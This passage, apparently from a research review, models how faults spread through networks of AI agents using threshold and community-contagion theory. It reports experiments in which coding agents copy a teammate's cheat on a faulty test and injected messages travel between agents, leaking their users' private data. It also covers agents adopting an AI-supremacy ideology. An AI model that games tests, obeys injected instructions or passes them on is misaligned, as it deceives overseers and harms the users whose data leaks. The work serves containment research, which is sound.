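In Watts's model, every sound neighbour protects an agent by lowering the share of its neighbours that are faulty. Vaid's experiments suggest that this protection depends on what the sound neighbours do.

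In one experiment, agents saw an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. The share of cheaters in view was one in six each time, so the drop came from the warnings.

When and where a warning appeared also mattered. Despite a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it had already been accepted in the record. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

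Sound neighbours can even push an agent towards the fault. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the work of six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test. These agents saw no cheating, but 14% of them cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record. Seeing honest work fail may persuade an agent that it cannot pass the test honestly. A model that counts every honest neighbour as protection would leave out this effect.

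### Agents that have already given way

The threshold rule assumes that an agent never switches back. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested something close to this by telling agents that they already held a claim and asking whether to keep or abandon it. The agents kept it almost every time, even when the claim was implausible and they would have needed many endorsements to adopt it. The assumption is therefore roughly right for these small models, as long as the agent remembers its earlier view.

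In Vaid's experiment, agents worked on one problem and then on a new one with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent, which clears its memory of the conversation, removed most of the effect, at least where the notes did not contain the cheat itself.

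### Do injected instructions need only one contact?

Two demonstrations from 2024 made it seem likely that injected instructions could spread between agents through a single contact. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari showed malicious text passing from one cooperating agent to the next without further help from the attacker. *Agent Smith* showed something similar with a single altered image, in simulated populations of up to a million agents. Both used models far behind current ones, so they show that such spread is possible but are weak evidence of how likely it is today.

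The Microsoft Research post *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. In one test, a message sent to one agent reached all six agents in the group. Each of them gave away private data belonging to the person it worked for and passed the message to another agent. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how much they could do.

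Every agent in this chain gave way after one message from one sender, so one contact can be enough. The probability per contact is harder to judge because Microsoft Research reports the outcome of a test, not a success rate over many attempts. Six contacts in a row would succeed in fewer than 2% of attempts if each had a 50% chance of working, and in 53% if each had a 90% chance. Unless the researchers tried many times, the chance per contact was probably high.

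*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures the process in more detail by separating two probabilities. Encounter is the chance that something an uninfected agent reads carries the fault. Conversion is the chance that the agent then adopts the attacker's goal. If an agent encountered the fault in 20% of its reads and converted in 90% of those cases, each read would carry an 18% risk of conversion. The arrangement of links mainly affects encounter, while the model and its instructions determine conversion. Because the risk is the product of the two, the reductions from a better layout and a more resistant model multiply.

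In the experiments, the first infected agent infected at least one other agent in 78–100% of runs, depending on the model. The success rate per attempt could be much lower, because the first agent may have had several chances. With five independent chances, a success rate of 26% each would give 78%. The models differed more clearly in how far the fault spread afterwards. From the same three starting agents, it reached nearly every agent in networks built on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but in networks built on GPT-5.6 Luna, a group of agents at the edge stayed uninfected in every run.

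An agent can also take on the attacker's goal but pass it on less reliably. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports an infection score of 0.98 for the goal alone but 0.71 for full infection, because agents often kept the goal but reworded the instruction that told them to pass it on. The threshold model leaves out this difference because it gives every faulty agent the same influence.

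Whether an agent adopts an idea that another agent urges on it depends on both the idea and the model. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model adopted an ideology of AI supremacy from an infected agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did adopt the harmless cause of whale welfare. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible than busy ones. The agents could exchange many messages, and converts helped persuade others, so the experiment can't show whether a single contact would have been enough.

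Other attacks relied on apparent agreement. In another Microsoft Research test, three accounts controlled by a single attacker vouched for one another, and many agents then disclosed information. Some refused, including one that replied, "a chorus is not a credential". A false accusation against one agent also gained force as more agents repeated it, and 42 agents eventually commented on it. Both cases resemble threshold spread. But the researchers did not report how the same agents responded to a single account, which may have been enough.

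Stronger models resist some attacks. According to Microsoft, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injected instructions that worked on smaller models in a simulated marketplace, while single malicious messages still spread in a network that included GPT-5. This comparison shows that resistance in one setting does not guarantee resistance in another. However, the models and attacks differed, so it is not evidence that being in a network weakens an agent.

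Resistance to attacks can also spread between agents. On Microsoft Research's platform, one agent's post about privacy became popular, and other agents later echoed the post's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. What neighbours say can therefore change an agent's response curve even if its model stays the same.

On balance, an injected instruction can spread through a single contact, but the probability ranges from near zero to very high. A cleaner test would give an agent the same instruction from one, two and three neighbours, as Vaid did with cheats. This would show whether repetition makes models that resist the first copy more likely to follow it.

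### One network, both kinds of spread

Dodds and Watts count spread as disease-like if one exposure is at least half as likely to infect an agent as two are. This test can roughly sort these results. Accepted cheats pass it in all three models, even after allowing for the agents that would have cheated anyway. The gun post also passes among agents with two or three contacts, because its probability of 82% is more than half of any possible probability. A claim that agents take seriously only after several endorsements fails the test and spreads only through reinforcement.

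The kind of spread that occurs depends on more than the model. GPT-5.6 Luna was the most easily influenced of the three models in Vaid's table, but the most resistant of the three whose networks are compared in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected one cause but adopted another. The threshold depends on the combination of model, instructions, content and endorsement, so a company that measures it for one kind of fault learns little about the others.

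In the network of four cliques of five, suppose the agent at the far end of a bridge ran on GPT-4.1 and responded as in Vaid's teams. A cheat that the automatic check had accepted would then cross the bridge about 86% of the time. A doubtful claim that needs several endorsements would almost always stop at the bridge, however many agents on the near side believed it. If the honest agents posted a warning before the check accepted the cheat, the bridge might stop the cheat too, with no change to the links.

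## When communities hold a cascade in and when they help it grow

A doubtful claim stops at a bridge because the agent on the far side has one faulty neighbour and four sound ones. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gives the general condition for this in populations that follow the same threshold rule as Watts's. He calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside it. If agents have threshold φ and every member of a group has more than a share 1 − φ of its neighbours inside the group, no fault can enter from outside.

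### A group that no fault can enter

If all members of such a group start out sound, they stay sound even when every agent outside the group is faulty. For any member to become faulty, one would have to switch first. Just before it switched, its only faulty neighbours would be outsiders, which make up less than a share φ of its neighbours. That is below its threshold, so it could not switch.

The converse also holds. When a cascade stops before every agent becomes faulty, less than a share φ of each surviving agent's neighbours are faulty, so more than a share 1 − φ are survivors too. The survivors therefore form a group of this kind, which means that only such a group can stop a cascade under a strict threshold rule.

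The lower the threshold φ, the more closed the group must be. An agent with 20 neighbours can have up to seven outside the group if φ is 0.4, but only three if φ is 0.18. Every member must stay within its limit; it is not enough for the group to do so on average. If one agent in a community of fifty reads mostly outsiders, it may fail, and the other 49 are safe only if they stay within their limits when that agent is counted as an outsider. The proof depends only on which agents each agent reads, so it also holds when reading is one-way.

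Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, show how such a barrier can fail. In their network of 17 people with a threshold of 2/5, two initial adopters win over five more, and then the spread stops at the edge of two close-knit groups. Lowering the threshold to 1/3 lets the new behaviour reach everyone. So does converting a well-placed person inside each group at the original threshold. In the larger group, which has seven members, converting either of two people would be enough, but converting either of two others would spread the behaviour no further. A community of agents that had kept a fault out could therefore still be overtaken if the fault became slightly more persuasive, or if it also started at a well-placed agent inside the community.

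A group can be cohesive without any clustering. Morris describes a hierarchy in which everyone has one superior and m subordinates. Clustering is zero because no two neighbours of the same person are neighbours of each other. Yet any person and everyone below them form a cohesive group, because only the person at the top has a neighbour outside it, and that is one neighbour out of m + 1. If everyone has nine subordinates, a fault with a threshold above 0.1 cannot spread into such a group from outside.

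A ring lattice is the reverse case, with high clustering but no barrier. In the ring of twenty agents, each agent has two neighbours on either side. If two adjacent agents are faulty, the next agent along has two faulty neighbours out of four. With a threshold of 0.5 it switches, then the one after it does, and the fault spreads around the whole ring. No stretch of the ring can block the fault, because the agent at the end of any stretch has half its neighbours outside it. In the four cliques of five, two faulty agents in one clique would spread the fault through that clique but no further.

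When thresholds are above one half and reading is mutual, a large network needs no barriers against a small number of seeds. An agent switches only when it has more faulty neighbours than sound ones, so each switch reduces the number of links between faulty and sound agents by at least one. Seeds that start with 30 links to sound agents can therefore make at most 30 other agents faulty, however big the network is. This limit doesn't hold when reading goes one way, because an agent may then have far more readers than agents it reads.

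### How a community can help a fault get started

The barrier protects the agents outside the community where the fault begins. Inside that community, the same links help the fault spread. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) measured both effects together in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*. They divided a random network into two equal communities, A and B, put all the seeds in A, and varied the share μ of links that cross between the two. At μ = 0 the communities are separate. At μ = 0.5 a link is as likely to cross as to stay inside, so the network effectively has no communities.

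Let s be the share of A's agents that are seeds, and let a and b be the shares of A and B that end up faulty. A neighbour of an agent in A is in A with probability 1 − μ and in B with probability μ, so it is faulty with probability

x = (1 − μ)a + μb

and for an agent in B the probability is

y = (1 − μ)b + μa

Now let H(x) be the chance that an agent has enough faulty neighbours to switch when each neighbour is faulty with probability x. With pₖ for the share of agents that have k neighbours, and C(k, m) for the number of ways to choose m of them,

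H(x) = Σₖ pₖ Σ_{m ≥ φk} C(k, m) xᵐ (1 − x)ᵏ⁻ᵐ

The outcome is then the smallest solution of

a = s + (1 − s)H(x) and b = H(y)

which one can find by starting from a = s and b = 0 and recalculating until the values settle. These equations treat neighbours as independent of one another, and Nematzadeh and colleagues found that they overstate the chance of a global cascade somewhat. A more careful version, which follows the fault outwards link by link, matched the simulations closely.

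The simulations had 131,056 agents with 20 neighbours on average and a threshold of 0.4. When seeds made up 10% of all agents, the fault hardly spread at any value of μ. At 13%, it took over all of A if few enough links crossed, but it never took over B. At 17%, the fault stayed in A when very few links crossed, took over the whole network at intermediate values of μ, and failed to spread even within A when many links crossed.

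This happens because concentrating the seeds in one community gives their neighbours more reinforcement. If 17% of all agents are seeds and all are in A, they make up 34% of A. When most of A's links stay inside, an average agent there starts with nearly seven faulty neighbours out of 20, close to the eight that would make it faulty. Without communities, an average agent starts with between three and four, and the fault dies out.

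This complicates the idea that losing a whole community counts as successful containment if the rest of the network is saved. At 13% seeds, strong communities limit the damage to half of the network, but the same seeds would have caused little further damage in a network without communities. The partial division at 17% is worse still, because the fault builds up in A and then spreads to the rest of the network.

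Global spread needed the fewest seeds at μ of about 0.22. The fault can enter B at this value because the links are random, so some agents have many more outside neighbours than the average of about four. On average, agents in B have 78% of their neighbours inside, well above the 60% that the cohesion condition requires at this threshold. But if each agent has exactly 20 neighbours and each neighbour is outside with probability 0.2175, about one agent in twenty has eight or more outside. Once the fault has spread through A, these agents switch even if they have no faulty neighbours in B.

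If all of A is faulty and each agent in B has exactly 20 neighbours, the equations give 5% of B faulty in the first step, then 12%, 25% and 64%, and nearly all of B after that. The first 5% would be a minor loss on its own, but those faulty agents cause more of the others to reach eight faulty neighbours at every later step.

Network designers can therefore protect a community better by limiting each agent's outside links than by keeping the average low. If no agent had more than seven of its 20 neighbours outside its community, B would be safe at this threshold even with 35% of all links crossing between communities. If links are placed at random, the cascade can spread through B with 22% crossing.

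In *Dynamics on Modular Networks with Heterogeneous Correlations*, Melnik, Porter and colleagues (2012) also found that cascades became global only when an intermediate number of links crossed between communities, this time in networks with more communities and with nodes that had uneven numbers of links. They used 25,000 nodes in communities of 2,500 to 5,000, set the threshold at 0.18, and seeded 5% of the largest community. The cascade stayed in that community when few links crossed and did not take off when too many did.

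Nematzadeh and colleagues saw the danger zone only for thresholds up to about 0.5. Above that, a fault in a close-knit community no longer spread beyond it. They also point out that a network with more communities needs a lower threshold for a complete cascade, because each community's bridges are divided among more of the others.

### The pause before the second community falls

A fault may take a long time to spread from one community to another. Galstyan and Cohen (2018), in *Cascading Dynamics in Modular Networks*, simulated a community of 5,000 nodes loosely linked to one of 15,000. Each node became active once a set number of its neighbours were active, and 10% of the smaller community was active at the start. When two active neighbours were enough, activity spread quickly through both communities. When four were needed, activity rose, appeared to level off, and then rose steeply again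 until every node was active.

The cascade paused because few links joined the two communities. By Galstyan and Cohen's figures, a node in the large community had 15 neighbours in its own community but only about 1.3 in the other. By chance, roughly one in twenty of these nodes would have four or more neighbours in the other community, and the second wave had to grow from those few.

They also derive a critical number of cross-links per node. The second community stays healthy indefinitely below that number and eventually fails above it, but just above it the failure can take an extremely long time. An operator who sees one team of agents fail and the next stay healthy for days can't tell from this alone which side of the critical value the network is on. The delay still leaves time to cut cross-links or repair the first team.

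### Why communities matter less when seeds are few

In *Impact of Community Structure on Cascades*, Moharrami, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) proved that dividing a sparse random network into two communities does not change the threshold at which a handful of initially faulty agents, or seeds, can start a global cascade. The proof applies when all agents switch at the same share of faulty neighbours and their numbers of neighbours vary as in a random graph. Communities had a large effect only when the seeds made up a fixed fraction of the population.

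The two results are consistent because the cascades grow in different ways. In a large sparse network, a single seed can spread a fault only through vulnerable agents, which become faulty when one neighbour is faulty. A bridge carries the fault to such an agent as well as any other link. Suppose each link from a faulty agent leads on average to g new links of the same kind, where g determines whether Watts's cascades grow. A share μ of the new links crosses to other communities and the rest stay inside, but the total is still g. Replacing links inside communities with bridges therefore changes where the fault goes first, but not whether it grows.

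In the network that Nematzadeh and colleagues used, almost no agent is vulnerable in this sense. With a threshold of 0.4, only an agent with at most two neighbours would be vulnerable, and the average was 20. A single seed therefore can't start a cascade there. The fault spreads only if several neighbours of the same agent are faulty, which is more likely when many seeds are in one community.

The location of the seeds matters as much as their number. If they are spread evenly over A and B in the equations above, a and b are equal, and x and y equal that same value whatever μ is. The communities therefore make a difference only when seeds are concentrated, as when the agents on one team all read the same poisoned document or an attacker targets a single team. Moharrami and colleagues also found in numerical examples that seeding only one community spread the behaviour further than seeding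 both equally, as long as the links between the communities were strong.

Their result assumes that the number of bridges grows with the size of the network. If two communities of a thousand agents share only three bridges, the agents at the receiving ends of those bridges may all happen to be resistant, and then a fault that spreads easily in one community never reaches the other.

Communities can also differ in how easily their members fail. Melnik and colleagues simulated two communities of 10,000 nodes each, with one link in 600 running between them. In the first, every node had four neighbours. In the second, half had four and half had twelve. At thresholds between 1/6 and 1/4, the first community failed completely while most of the second survived, because one faulty neighbour can make a node with four neighbours fail but not one with twelve. A calculation that used only the overall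 mix of degrees, without the communities, wrongly predicted that the twelve-neighbour nodes would fail too.

The method they used extends earlier work by one of them, James Gleeson, and it does not require a sharp threshold. It takes any response curve F(m, k), the probability that an agent with k neighbours becomes faulty when m of them are, and allows a different curve in each community. To avoid counting a fault that an agent itself passed on, the calculation first asks how likely an agent is to become faulty while one particular neighbour is still sound. For an agent with k neighbours, that leaves k − 1 that could be faulty:

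q′ = s + (1 − s) Σₘ C(k − 1, m) q̄ᵐ (1 − q̄)ᵏ⁻¹⁻ᵐ F(m, k)

Here s is the chance that the agent is a seed, q̄ is the current chance that one of its other neighbours is faulty, averaged over the communities where that neighbour might be, and q′ is the agent's updated chance of being faulty. Repeating the calculation follows the cascade step by step.

Curves like those Baumann and Starnini measured could go directly into this formula. To use it, the probability of switching must never fall as more neighbours become faulty, and the network must have few short loops apart from its division into communities. On a Facebook network of two universities, where a node's neighbours are often connected to each other, neither this method nor the simpler ones predicted threshold cascades very well.

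### Cliques, trees and triangles

Short loops let a fault reach the same agent by two routes. Suppose that U, V and W are all neighbours of one another, that V fails when one neighbour is faulty, and that W fails when two are. If U becomes faulty, V fails, which gives W two faulty neighbours, so W fails too. Without the link between U and V, W would have been safe. This second route is a weakness of close-knit groups, but these groups also help contain a fault because they leave it few other agents to reach.

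Blume, Easley and colleagues (2011), in *Which Networks Are Least Susceptible to Cascading Failures?*, compared networks in which every node has the same number of neighbours and fails once the number of failed neighbours reaches a randomly drawn threshold. They ranked the networks by the highest probability of failure that any node faces. Separate cliques were safest for some mixtures of thresholds, while trees, which have no loops, were safest for others. A tree of triangles, which lies between the two, was safest for others still.

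A small calculation shows how this can happen. It compares three networks in which every agent has three neighbours. In the first, the agents form separate cliques of four. In the second, they form an infinite tree. In the third, each agent belongs to one triangle and has one more link that leads to another triangle. The table gives the average number of further agents that fail when a single seed fails.

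| Share of agents that switch at one / two / three faulty neighbours | Cliques of four | Tree | Tree of triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 1.32 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 12% / 6% / 82% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

In a tree, a single seed can cause failures only among agents that fail when one neighbour is faulty. If 30% of agents do, the seed's three neighbours contribute 0.9 failures on average, the six agents beyond them 0.54, the next twelve 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.25. In cliques, these chains stop after three agents, so cliques are the safest of the three networks in the first row.

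In the second row, few agents switch when one neighbour is faulty, but many switch when two are. The tree is now safest because its chains of failures soon end, while in a clique each early failure has a good chance of making an agent that needs two faulty neighbours switch. In the third row, the dangers from long chains and from repeated exposure within a group are about equal. Triangles are slightly safer here because they shorten the chains and give a fault fewer second routes to the same agent than cliques do.

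These cliques have no bridges, which makes them look slightly better at containing faults than they would otherwise. More importantly, the best layout depends on how many agents switch when they have one faulty neighbour compared with two. A company can change that by updating a model or rewriting an instruction, so the best layout may change too.

### Reinforcement against reach

The models discussed so far assume that a single neighbour either can or cannot pass on a fault. Measured response curves rarely fit this assumption, and a small chance of adoption after one contact can change which network spreads a fault further. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) gave each exposure a probability p₁ of success until an individual had met a set number of different adopters, and a higher probability p₂ after that. They compared ring lattices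 with random networks of the same size and degree.

In a lattice, an adopter's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, so they soon have enough adopting neighbours to reinforce the behaviour and raise the probability of adoption to p₂. In a random network, the same number of links reaches more new individuals, but mostly at the lower probability p₁. If p₁ is close to zero and p₂ is close to one, the behaviour spreads further in the lattice. If p₁ is high enough to sustain the spread on its own, the behaviour spreads at least as far in the random network, and faster.

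For a random network in which everyone has k neighbours and each adopter influences others for T steps, the critical value is

p₁* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

At p₁*, each adopter wins over one new individual on average. With ten neighbours, p₁* is 11% if adopters influence others for one step and 2.3% if they do so for five. Faults in shared files or a team's record may stay readable for a long time, so even a small chance of adoption per reading could be enough for them to spread.

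Lattices reached at least 5% more of the network in at most 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂ where p₂ was at least as large as p₁. The 22% figure is for ten neighbours, one step of influence, and reinforcement starting with the second adopter. The share was smaller with longer influence or when reinforcement needed more adopters. Lattices never had this lead unless p₂ was at least about 1.9 times p₁.

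Sassine and Rahmandad (2024) also found, in *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?*, that even a low probability of adoption after a single contact is enough to favour diffusion in random networks. In the model in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), with a threshold of θ neighbours and a network of n individuals, random links speed up the spread if the probability of adoption below the threshold is at least of the order of n^(−1/θ). For 10,000 agents and a threshold of two, that is of the order of 1%.

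These results favour clustering for containment. In at least 78% of the combinations that Wan and colleagues tried, the behaviour did not reach noticeably more individuals on the lattice than on the random network, and it often spread more slowly. But the 78% is a share of possible settings, and real faults may not be spread evenly across them. Wan and colleagues note that p₂ is rarely more than twice p₁ in studies of people. The ratio could be much larger for agents that take a claim seriously only after several other agents have endorsed it, and those are the claims that spread best through clustered networks.

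Since ring lattices have no communities, these figures also say little about a network with a few bridges between separate teams.

### Faults that need only one contact

In single-contact spread, neither cohesion nor reinforcement matters. A community's only protection is that few links lead out of it. Suppose that a fault has taken over a community with four bridges, and that each bridge passes it on 10% of the time. The fault stays inside only if all four fail to carry it, which has a probability of

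0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The fault escapes the community about one time in three, even though each of the four bridges looks fairly safe. To contain it 95% of the time, each bridge would have to pass it on less than 1.3% of the time.

If the 10% chance applies to each round of work and nobody repairs the faulty agents, the community only delays the fault. The chance that it is still inside falls to 43% after two rounds and 12% after five. Repairs can stop the fault from ever getting out. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard model, in which infected nodes pass on an infection at one rate and recover at another. The probability that a bridge carries the fault before the agent at its near end recovers is the infection rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If a bridge takes ten hours on average to pass on the fault, that probability is 9%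 when repairs average one hour and 50% when they average ten. With four bridges, the slower repairs reduce the chance of keeping the fault inside from 68% to 6%.

The number of links between communities matters just as much. Melnik and colleagues modelled single-contact spread on their network of 25,000 nodes, where 20% of each node's links led to other communities. A calculation that ignored the communities predicted the size of the outbreak as accurately as one that included them. The smallest community had about 5,000 links leading out. If each link had a 0.1% chance of carrying a fault, the fault would still escape more than 99% of the time.

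When each community has only a few bridges to others, whole communities behave like single agents in a larger network. Suppose each community has four bridges, all to different communities, and a fault takes over every community it enters. A fault that arrives over one bridge can leave by the other three. If it has a 10% chance of crossing each one, it reaches 0.3 more communities on average and dies out. If the chance is 40%, it reaches 1.2 on average and can keep spreading through the whole network.

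## Experiments with clustered and community networks of agents

In theory, clustering slows a fault that can spread through a single contact and helps one that needs several contacts to spread. In experiments with AI agents, clustering has sometimes slowed spread and sometimes helped it. Most of these experiments used lattices or similar networks, which are clustered but have no communities, so they cannot show whether dividing a network into communities contains faults. The few that included communities measured how the whole group's behaviour drifted, not how far a planted fault spread.

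### Cheating on a lattice

In Vaid's networks of 256 coding agents, each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. The clustered networks were 16-by-16 triangular lattices that wrapped around at the edges. An agent's neighbours formed a ring around it, and each was linked to the two beside it, which gives a clustering of 0.4. In the random networks, Vaid reshuffled the links, so an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to one another. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents that always submitted correct code. The other 191 agents were free to choose, and all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. No submission was labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

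Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of this size. The 12 networks also differed in the programming problem and in whether the honest agents posted warnings. Judging by the number of agents Vaid reports for each condition, the comparison uses only two clustered and two random networks. If the layout had no effect, there would still be a one in six chance that both random networks had more cheating than both clustered ones.

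The experiment was also short. The free agents made their choices in four rounds, and on the lattice cheating could spread outward by only one ring of agents per round. It could therefore reach at most 60 agents besides the planted cheater, compared with nearly all the agents in a random network. The gap between the layouts may reflect how fast cheating spread rather than how far it would eventually have gone.

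The fault also had sources other than the planted cheater. In the first round, 11% of the free agents cheated, or about 21 per network, although only six could see the planted cheat. At least 15 agents per network therefore cheated without seeing another agent do it. A likely cause is that they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test, which also encouraged cheating in Vaid's smaller teams. Any layout would have more difficulty containing a fault that starts in 15 scattered places than one that starts with a single agent.

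The overall cheating rate of 2% among agents without a cheating neighbour looks low, because about 8% of them must have cheated in the first round alone. The 2% figure may include a second programming problem, on which all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even those from agents next to the planted cheater. The difference between the layouts therefore comes entirely from the other problem.

Warnings affected cheating more than the network's layout did. When the planted honest agents warned that the test was faulty, 12% of agents cheated after three further rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. That 18-percentage-point difference is more than twice the gap between the clustered and random networks. But a quarter of the agents in each network were planted honest agents, so an average agent had one or two of them among its six neighbours. Warnings might reduce cheating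 less in networks where fewer agents are sure to post them.

### Doubtful claims on a ring

Clustering had the opposite effect when Banerjee and Moghaddas put their agents on networks. They arranged 30 agents in a ring and linked each to the three nearest on either side, which gives a clustering coefficient of 0.60. For comparison, they rewired every link at random, which kept the average at six neighbours but lowered the coefficient to 0.20. About 12% of the agents started out believing that it would be 36°C in Boston the next day. At each of 15 steps, they calculated the share of an undecided agent's neighbours who believed the claim, gave it to the model as a number out of ten peers, and let the model decide. Believers kept the claim for the rest of the run.

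Banerjee and Moghaddas ran each layout 100 times, then repeated the experiment with a second model and with a claim about commuting times. The table gives the average share of agents that believed the claim at the end.

| Model and topic | Clustered ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

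The ring tended to have larger cascades in all three cases, but individual runs varied a lot. When one run was picked at random from each layout, the ring's cascade was the larger one about 68% of the time in the first case and about 60% in the other two, counting ties as half.

In both layouts, the average agent starts with fewer than one believing neighbour. But on the ring, a few believers that happen to be adjacent can persuade the agents beside them one after another. The agent next to an unbroken row of believers always has three believers among its six neighbours, which the prompt presents as five out of ten. On the random network, the same few believers would share fewer neighbours.

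Banerjee and Moghaddas deliberately chose claims on the border between those that convince nearly all agents and those that convince few. The network's layout would probably matter less for claims far from that border. The ring also has no communities, so the experiment shows that local reinforcement can contribute to a cascade, but not how well a boundary between communities would contain one.

### A consensus that outlasts its cause

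In another experiment, Banerjee and Moghaddas tested whether a false consensus disappears when its source does. In a hub-heavy network of 30 agents, they raised the share of permanent believers in a false claim from zero to 40% in steps, then lowered it to zero again. The other agents could now abandon the claim as well as adopt it.

Establishing the consensus took considerable pressure, but once all the agents believed the claim, they went on believing it even after the last permanent believer was removed. For Qwen, the gap between the results when adding permanent believers and when removing them was nearly four times as large for implausible claims as for plausible ones, mainly because implausible claims were harder to establish.

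Removing the original seeds may therefore do nothing for a community that has already accepted the claim, and that community can go on exposing its neighbours to the fault. Operators would have to act before the consensus forms or correct many agents at once. These conclusions are tentative because nobody gave the agents evidence against the claim, and the prompt reminded each believer that it currently believed the claim. The experiment also used only hub-heavy networks, so it doesn't show whether clustering makes a consensus harder to undo.

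### Why clustering may slow one fault and help another

The two studies could disagree because their faults need different numbers of contacts to spread. On Vaid's lattice, a new cheater has five neighbours besides the agent it copied. Two of them are also neighbours of that agent, so they have already seen a cheat, and only three are newly exposed. On the random network, nearly all five are newly exposed. If one cheating neighbour is usually enough to make an agent cheat, the links to the two agents already exposed add little, and clustering slows the spread.

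If an agent becomes faulty only when two of its neighbours are faulty, those same two links carry the fault, because the agents at their ends now have two cheating neighbours. The ring reinforces the fault even more, since two adjacent agents on it share four neighbours.

The evidence about the agents fits this explanation. When an unlabelled record showed that one of six teammates had cheated, 76% of Luna agents cheated too, so a second cheater could raise the rate by at most a third. In the simulations by Wan and colleagues, lattices had a clear lead only when reinforcement nearly doubled the chance of adoption. By contrast, doubtful claims about the weather convince few agents until several peers have endorsed them.

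But the fit is not perfect. In Vaid's networks, only 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, so there is more room for a second cheating neighbour to raise the rate. Cheating rates for agents with exactly one, two and three cheating neighbours would help to show whether it does.

The studies also differ in many other ways, any of which could affect the result. Vaid's agents ran on a commercial model, wrote programs and read working code. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents ran on small open models, answered with one word and were told to go along when enough trusted peers agreed. A quarter of Vaid's agents could never become faulty, and the free agents could see honest work fail. In the other study, every agent could adopt the claim, and undecided neighbours appeared as peers who had not given a view. A cleaner test would run both faults on the same agents and the same pair of networks.

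Two further studies varied the layout but add little on this point. *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025) compared four kinds of network, with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, and found that rumours reached the largest share of agents in a small-world network, a ring lattice in which a few links lead to distant agents instead of nearby ones. Either the network's high clustering or its shortcuts could explain this result. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that unsupported claims spread less when agents communicated sparsely and locally, and more in highly connected networks. This comparison does not separate the effect of how the links are arranged from the effect of how many there are.

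Results from people can't fill the gap, because AI agents do not reliably reproduce them. Banerjee and Moghaddas based their study on a 2010 experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola, in which a behaviour spread further among people in clustered networks than in random ones. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the direction of effects known from classic human studies, then simulated 30 such experiments with agents. On their measure of agreement with the human results, the best model scored 0.847 for its predictions but only 0.453 for its simulations. Agents may therefore behave differently from people in a network experiment even if the model they are based on can predict what people did.

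### Opinions in two communities

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) tested a network with communities. They measured how quickly a group of agents lost its variety of opinion, but did not plant a fault. That loss matters for containment because agents that all think alike can't check one another's work independently.

Each group had 25 agents with different roles and starting opinions. They discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds, reading what their neighbours had written in the previous round. In each run, all the agents used the same model, which was one of three small open models. A fourth model rated each agent's position on a scale from −1 to 1, and the variance of these ratings measured how far apart the opinions were.

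The community network had two groups, of 12 and 13 agents. Two agents in the same group had a 44% chance of being linked, and two agents in different groups had an 11% chance. The table compares it with a fully connected network and a small-world one, with 36 runs of each. The average variance was 0.573 after the first round, before any agent had read another's text.

| Network | Average number of neighbours | Variance after ten rounds | Runs in which all agents that took a side took the same one |
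|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 21 |
| Two communities | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 20 |
| Small-world | 6.0 | 0.165 | 12 |

The community network ended up close to the fully connected one, even though its agents had only about a quarter as many neighbours. Part of the loss would have occurred under any arrangement of links, because agents that read only their own earlier text still lost 44% of their variance on average, nearly all of it in the second round.

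Fadel and colleagues do not claim that the structure had an effect. They warn that comparing two networks does not isolate the effect of structure unless their agents have equal numbers of neighbours. The only clear difference was between the fully connected network, whose agents had 24 neighbours, and the small-world network, whose agents had six. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the agents' self-declared positions instead of the ratings.

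The comparison between the community and small-world networks is fairer, because their agents had similar numbers of neighbours. The small-world network kept more variety in 23 of 36 matched pairs and less in 11, a result just short of statistical significance. There were also only three versions of each kind of network, and every model and topic used the same three, so the quirks of one version could have affected many runs.

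The two communities also had little chance to contain a view. Both started with a similar mix of opinions, so no view was confined to one of them. About 17 links, roughly a fifth of the total, ran between them. That is close to the share at which a fault needed the fewest seeds to take over both communities in the simulations by Nematzadeh and colleagues. The communities ended with clearly different opinions in only one of the 36 runs. A more direct test of containment would have put all the supporters of one view in the same community and joined it to the other by two or three links.

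### Communities against hubs with equal numbers of links

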